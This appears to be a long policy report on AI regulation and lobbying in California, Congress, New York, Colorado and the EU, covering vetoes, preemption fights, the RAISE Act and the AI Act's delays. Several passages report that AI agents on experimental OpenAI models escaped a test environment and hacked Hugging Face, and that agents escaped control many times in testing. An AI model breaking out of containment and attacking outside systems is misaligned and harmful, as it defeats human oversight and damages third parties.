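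Industry money may still influence California's legislators, but they passed both SB 1047 and AB 1064, and the governor vetoed them. The legislature last overrode a veto in 1979, so a company that wants to block a bill needs to persuade only the governor, even after the bill has passed.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. SB 53 had been in force for six months but did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when it kills or injures someone. SB 1047 had defined such incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways that made a critical harm more likely. Wiener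 told Pho that leaving such attacks out of SB 53 was a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom signed two laws on independent checks. SB 813 lets the state certify organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to study mandatory audits and a "kill switch", two of the main ideas in the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Both his veto letter and the new order cited the 32 leading AI companies based in California. He used the figure in the letter to introduce a warning about harming the industry, and in the order to support his argument that regulation and growth go together.

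The resulting recommendations came out in November. They go further than SB 1047 in several ways, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026):

- State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill feel pressure to stay friendly with it.
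- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would disclose how much computing they devote to it.

California would set baseline safety standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In the same announcement, Newsom accused Donald Trump of letting the fox guard the henhouse by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53 partly shares that fault because it lets each developer write its own safety plan.

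Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the proposals on independent evaluation. He had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, and he co-wrote Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a 13-author Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. He is a former justice of the state's supreme court and knows the subject well. Still, California has few such experts to consult, and the companies can hire them.

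### Enforcement so far

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. The group could make this argument only because companies now have to publish their plans and follow them, which is how a transparency law should work, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

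On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's law against unfair business practices and a public-nuisance provision from 1872, but not SB 53. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

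The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that every major AI lab has faced the same problem, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the dispute yet. California had a law devoted to frontier AI, but if Bonta's account is accurate, officials still had to learn about most of these incidents through an investigation that OpenAI resisted.

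The suit shows that a state can act against a powerful company without waiting for a new statute. But under old, general laws, a judge has to decide after the fact what counts as reasonable testing, which may take years, whereas every developer would know in advance under a specific rule.

### A new governor

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, won the 2026 election to succeed Newsom, who could not run again. During the campaign neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's safety proposals, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

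According to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws not yet passed. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Another state senator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Three years earlier, Senator Blumenthal had told a hearing in Washington that a pause was not going to happen. Becker's bill may fail, but legislators in the industry's home state are now discussing whether to slow AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in a technopoly cannot imagine refusing a technology.

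Becerra would find it awkward to veto a shutdown power that he has publicly asked for. The new legislature, which meets on December 7, will still have to decide who chooses the auditors, how large the fines are and whether the state can act before anyone gets hurt. Legislators made concessions on fines and early action between the first draft of SB 1047 and the final text of SB 53.

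## Has the industry stopped American states from regulating AI?

A single act of Congress could override most of California's AI laws. Many technology companies want such an act because it would spare them from fighting separate bills in 50 states. By early December 2026, Congress had refused, and states were still passing AI laws, though some were enacted late or in a much weaker form.

### The case for one national rule

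A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants may have customers in every state. If each state requires different tests, notices and records, the firm will need lawyers before it has much revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

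Supporters also argue that a patchwork of state rules would weaken American companies and give China an advantage, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. But so far, the state laws on the most advanced models mostly require plans and reports, which are unlikely to make American companies fall behind.

A better argument rests on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. A model trained in Texas and used in Maine is plainly part of that commerce. About one American in nine lives in California, yet its legislature can in practice set rules for every frontier developer, and voters elsewhere have no say. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that AI's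 risks "don't stop at state lines", a point that someone who wants strict rules could accept.

The historical record partly supports the companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has rarely preempted state laws just because they differed. The industry also had to form a truly national market, and even then Congress seldom took over a whole policy area. Frontier models fit the description of a national market well, unlike a Denver landlord's use of AI to choose tenants.

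One objection to preempting state AI laws is that Congress has no comparable rules to replace them. Whitford (2025) reported in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that Congress can instead set minimum standards and let states go further, and cites the Clean Air Act as a model.

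Companies that face several state laws have a reason to accept a federal one. If Congress removed the state laws first, the companies could oppose a later federal bill, and most bills in Congress fail anyway. The complaint about start-ups is also weaker for frontier models, because California and New York both impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

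### A ten-year ban loses by 99 to 1

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget bill of about 1,000 pages. They chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House approved the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

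The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban so that states enforcing AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed on a five-year version with Cruz, but abandoned it a day later and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to delete it.

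The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for deletion once he was sure to lose, but it does show that hardly any senator wanted to be on record supporting the ban. Blackburn's role also fits Olson's theory about small groups with a lot to lose. Nashville's music business had a specific law to defend, and its senator helped defeat a measure that mattered to much larger companies.

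The companies' allies tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add preemption to it, and Trump publicly called for "one federal standard". Governors, state legislators and attorneys general, many of them Republicans, again objected. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology. In early December Scalise gave up on using the defence bill, so members never had to vote on preemption.

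### What an executive order can do

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which attacked state AI laws without Congress. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, attributes it to David Sacks, the White House adviser. It gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
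- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose some federal broadband funds.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

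A president cannot repeal a state law. The Constitution puts federal statutes above state ones, but an executive order only instructs federal staff. Federal lawyers can ask a court to strike down a state law, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) sets out the grounds they could use. One is that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Conditions on federal grants can also be challenged in court if Congress did not authorise them.

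The agencies moved slowly. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for the list and still had not published it in late April, when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit in Colorado, its first court case against a state AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's announcement of the case did not mention the task force.

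On July 1 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had already replaced its law in May (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

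The administration also backed a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which is used to make fake nude pictures of real people. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated free speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the free-speech question is still open. The company has appealed.

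By the end of November 2026, these efforts had produced no court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. The order may still have discouraged some states from legislating, though that is hard to measure. It did not discourage the larger Democratic states. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois legislators passed theirs in May. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill that month. He signed it, although he had helped stop similar bills in 2024 and 2025 by threatening vetoes.

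### Obernolte and Trahan offer a trade

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as co-sponsors. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, binding federal rules would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay independent auditors licensed by a federal agency. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put the maximum fine at $1 million a day.

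That agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with the $15 million it was getting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). With that money, officials might have learned much more about the models without relying on the companies that make them. The audits also went beyond California's SB 53, which doesn't require any.

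In exchange, the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could help enforce the national version. Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalising a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) added that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration friendly to the companies could therefore have blocked state enforcement and then enforced the rules leniently itself.

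The trade was unpopular with industry, unions and members of both parties. The industry group NetChoice attacked the "aggressive auditing regime". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

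Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules. He said the draft turned the "floor" of state AI law into a "federal ceiling". Unlike a federal floor, a ceiling bars states from adding stricter rules of their own, so if AI changes faster than Congress acts, nobody can respond. Carson's group had already been running advertisements in Trahan's home state.

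The sponsors reworked the proposal for seven weeks and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would protect state laws on children and on how businesses use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. But the bill dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state rules would end immediately and permanently, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop.

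On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of another rewrite with "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal bill does. She has not yet released the full text. In 18 months, the leading proposal in Congress had gone from a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws to a federal minimum standard. That would do little for a company that wants a single set of rules, because California could still pass stricter ones and the company would also have federal auditors.

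### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. An industry super PAC later targeted the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. After the bill passed, technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who took six months to decide whether to sign it.

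New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass changes agreed in private. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with text from SB 53. Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, kept some of their own provisions, and Hochul signed the compromise that December. The table compares the bill that legislators passed with the law after the agreed changes.

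| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100m spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500m in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Developer must write, follow and publish it | Kept |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Kept |
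| State office for frontier AI | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10m, then $30m for repeat violations | $1m, then $3m |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

Hochul removed the ban on dangerous releases, as California had done between SB 1047 and SB 53, and cut the fines by 90%. But New York gained an office with staff to oversee the companies, and its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than SB 53's 15 days. The law's close similarity to SB 53 also weakens the industry's argument that preemption is needed to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

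It is harder to say why Hochul wanted the changes. Companies asked for a weaker law and got one, which fits Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture better than Newsom's veto does. But she could also reasonably have wanted to match California, and Trump was threatening to sue states with stricter rules. Whatever her reasons, she weakened a bill that nearly every legislator had voted for, and she did so in private negotiations.

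### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It required both the developers of these systems and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to assess the risks each year, tell people when AI was involved and offer an appeal against unfavourable decisions. Governor Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the law in May 2024 but said he had reservations, and he asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

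Colorado legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI act. Technology companies wanted narrower duties, but so did the hospitals, schools and local employers that would have had to do the assessments it required. An attempt to amend the act failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, a compromise between consumer groups and industry broke down over who should be liable when a system discriminates. Legislators settled for moving the start date to June 30, 2026.

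On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI act, and on April 24 the Justice Department joined the case. In its complaint, the department argued that a business liable for unequal results would adjust its AI system by race or sex to equalize them, which would itself be discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, accused states such as Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The legal argument deserves an answer, but no court has ruled on it. On April 27, the judge agreed to a joint request from Colorado and xAI to pause enforcement (Gibson, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026).

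On May 14 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, that the state attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26, and that enforcement was still suspended in October.

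Polis and many legislators had wanted to weaken the act long before xAI sued, and the June start date was forcing them to decide, so the lawsuit was not the only reason they replaced it. The suit probably helped those who wanted fewer duties, since a state that expects to lose in court has less reason to defend them. Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years from the signing of the first act to the start of its replacement. In that time, employers and banks have been free to adopt new AI systems without any of the duties that legislators voted for in 2024.

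### Public votes and private changes

When legislators have to vote in public, the companies usually lose. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is the only recorded vote either chamber has held specifically on preemption, but the failed attempts at preemption through the defence bill and the June draft suggest that the companies' allies expected to lose other votes too. In New York, only one state senator voted against the RAISE Act. This pattern roughly fits Baumgartner and colleagues' findings on the advantage of existing policy.

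The companies have had more success after legislatures vote than before. Hochul and Polis used their power to sign or refuse bills to get laws with fewer duties than legislators had first passed. Delay also helped, because it gave opponents more chances to weaken or block the laws in another session, in negotiations or in court.

Executive action has achieved less than its prominence suggests. It contributed to the pause in Colorado and failed in Minnesota. The funding threat has been hard to carry out without the Commerce Department's list. Still, a lawsuit costs the federal government very little, and a small state may soften a law rather than spend years defending it.

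The states pass the first of the four tests of oversight with some difficulty. They have enacted binding rules that powerful firms opposed, and no federal law has removed them. They do worse on the second test, that rules should survive, because the most demanding provisions in New York and Colorado never took effect.

### The next Congress

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. AI has since become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. In a public letter, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI. He also proposed a select committee on AI and suggested that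 Congress consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and hold them liable for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who is in line to chair it, had published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

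Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, worry about the process senators will follow. In 2023 Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in closed meetings and invited many of the industry's chief executives to them. Congress passed no broad AI law afterwards. Open hearings would let the public hear which companies raised which objections, though they would not guarantee a better result.

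A strong federal law will still be difficult to pass. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need at least 11, as well as two-thirds of the House. In March his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is far from Van Hollen's plan. Trump might refuse to sign a bill without the kind of preemption that most Democrats have opposed for the past 18 months. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

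Without Trump's signature, the new majorities can keep a ban on state laws out of the budget and the defence bill, where Republican leaders tried to put one in 2025. Their committees can also subpoena AI companies for documents and testimony, as California's attorney general has done, and publish what they find.

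## Have European AI rules held up against lobbying?

Many of the companies that fight AI bills in American states also lobby in Brussels, but they cannot spend as freely on European elections. France, for example, has banned company donations to parties and candidates since 1995, and the EU caps donations to its Europe-wide parties. The EU has also passed a broad, binding AI law, which Congress has never done. If campaign money were the main thing weakening AI rules, Europe's should have held up much better than America's, but they have held up only somewhat better. Much of the EU law now applies, but the EU has postponed the law's most extensive duties until at least December 2027.

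### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by how people use it. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as those in hiring, education, policing and border control, if the provider manages the risks, tests for accuracy and makes human oversight possible. Chatbots must tell users they are machines, and deepfakes must carry labels. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office polices the model developers, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum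 fine for a model developer at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than $10 billion, while California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, did not mention general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) set out to cover them in 2022, and one option was to treat them all as high-risk.

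OpenAI lobbied against that option, according to Commission records that Time obtained. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a first meeting in June 2022 and a seven-page paper that the company sent officials that September. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though it could be used in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have applied the high-risk label to any system whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted to exempt some uses in hiring and schools, such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

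The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and exempted systems that only assist human decisions. It instead gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI said it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

OpenAI's intent and actions are unusually well documented here, but their effect is less clear. Google and Microsoft had been making similar arguments, which had some merit, since a model that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check is less dangerous than one that marks the exam. Parliament's text was also stricter than the 2021 draft, which had no duties for these models. OpenAI did not stop the law from expanding, but it probably helped to limit the expansion.

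A cruder tactic, threatening to leave Europe, failed. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" there if it could not comply with the planned AI rules. He withdrew the threat within days, and the European Parliament approved its version of the rules three weeks later.

### European start-ups join in

Parliament still had to agree the law with the member governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no fines at first. France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both start-ups lobbied against strict duties on models, as did the large American companies. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped Mistral lobby.

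The start-ups reasonably argued that compliance would cost them proportionally more than it would cost Google, and politicians found it easier to defend a French company than a Californian one. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, describes how the industry used the theme of innovation to frame Europe's choices, partly by funding research. SOMO grants that the organisations it criticises may believe their own analysis, in which case the money mostly determines which sincere opinions officials hear most often.

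Negotiators settled the law in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the negotiators "severely watered down" most of the binding duties on general-purpose models. The complaint is fair if the law is compared with Parliament's text, but the three governments had wanted to begin without fines, and they lost. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some MEPs felt the talk of European champions had misled them.

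### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants, but model developers had separate workshops with the people in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this privileged access. Because the developers knew the most about the models, there was good reason to consult them, but also to include others in those workshops.

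The Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

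### Spending and meetings in Brussels

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million a year for EU lobbying. Together they declared €73 million, 58% more than in 2020 and more than the biggest lobbyists in any other sector. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta spent far more in the United States, $26.3 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

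The same two groups had published a total of €151 million in October 2025. That figure covered all 733 digital industry groups registered in Brussels (TechCentral.ie, 2025), so the €73 million does not represent a fall in spending. The wider total was €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

Both totals come from the EU's Transparency Register, where companies report their own spending within broad bands. LobbyControl normally uses the bottom of each band, which makes its totals too low. But companies also overstate their spending. LobbyControl removed 16 entries that looked implausibly high, and a 2025 complaint by LobbyControl and its partner led to €47.7 million of corrections, nearly all reductions or deletions. The register is not legally binding, so nobody can fine a company for a false figure.

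The two groups counted 146 industry meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, or about three every working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

Across all industries, companies and business associations had 69% of the meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. Businesses had over four times as many meetings as NGOs, although the register lists fewer than twice as many businesses as NGOs. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* counts 27,523 meetings since December 2024, more than in the previous five-year term, but this is poor evidence of more lobbying because the Commission now makes many more of its officials record their meetings.

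### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, the part on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
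|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that existing systems had until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machines | August 2027 | August 2028 |
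| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2026 |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's lobbying papers. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted to delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after technical standards were ready. CCIA, which also campaigns against state AI laws in America, asked for a similar delay to the whole Act. The Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that MEPs preferred to make those dates fixed, so the industry got a long delay with a definite end.

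Meta had asked for a broader pause in the implementation and enforcement of the Act, but the EU refused to pause the rules on Meta's own models. Many of those who gained most from the delay were banks, employers, hospitals and machinery makers. This fits DigitalEurope's (2026) reply to its critics that large technology companies are a small part of its membership and that its proposals respond to problems across European industry.

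### Why the EU agreed to a delay

The high-risk duties are vague without technical standards, which specify, for example, how accurate a system must be. The bodies writing the standards missed their original deadline of April 2025. Governments were late too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025. The table supports this explanation, because the long delays fell on the duties that needed standards, and model developers already had their code. However, industry staff help write the standards, so companies were asking for more time partly because of delays in work they were helping to do.

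Fears about the economy came from inside the EU as well as from companies. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the AI Act and data protection law in a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Less than two weeks later Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI", supposedly from European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. The letter was misleading, but it came too late to have influenced Draghi.

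Some independent critics wanted the EU to loosen the Act further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says that she thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) writes that in July industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

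Pressure from the US government is harder to separate from lobbying because companies asked for it. In February 2025, Kaplan said Meta would seek Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. LobbyControl reports that in March 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under a competition law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. That case did not involve the AI Act, but officials who enforce the Act now have reason to expect similar pressure.

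The unfinished standards would probably have forced some delay even without lobbying, but they don't explain why the Commission prepared the Omnibus mostly with industry. Of the 138 participants in its five "reality check" workshops, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society.

Postponing rules also gives opponents more time, as in Colorado. Meta has told the Irish government, which chairs meetings of EU ministers in the second half of 2026, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short". The company wants a "complete overhaul" of Europe's digital rules. The Omnibus proposals on data protection are still in dispute, and Duffy (2026) says in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that Germany and Ireland are supporting the industry's campaign to weaken them.

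### A new ban and the first enforcement

The Commission's proposal did not ban nudification systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, then caused worldwide outrage by producing sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). MEPs insisted on adding a ban. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the negotiations, presents the ban as a gain won alongside a limited concession on machinery.

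The ban, which took effect on December 2, covers systems made to produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable safeguards against such use. A company can therefore break the law by selling a general-purpose chatbot without these safeguards, even if it never intended the chatbot to produce such material. Legislators can evidently add a strict rule to a bill meant to loosen rules, at least when the harm is obvious and few people will defend it.

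Enforcement against model developers has started slowly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. These steps could give officials information that companies do not volunteer. Officials needed such information in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

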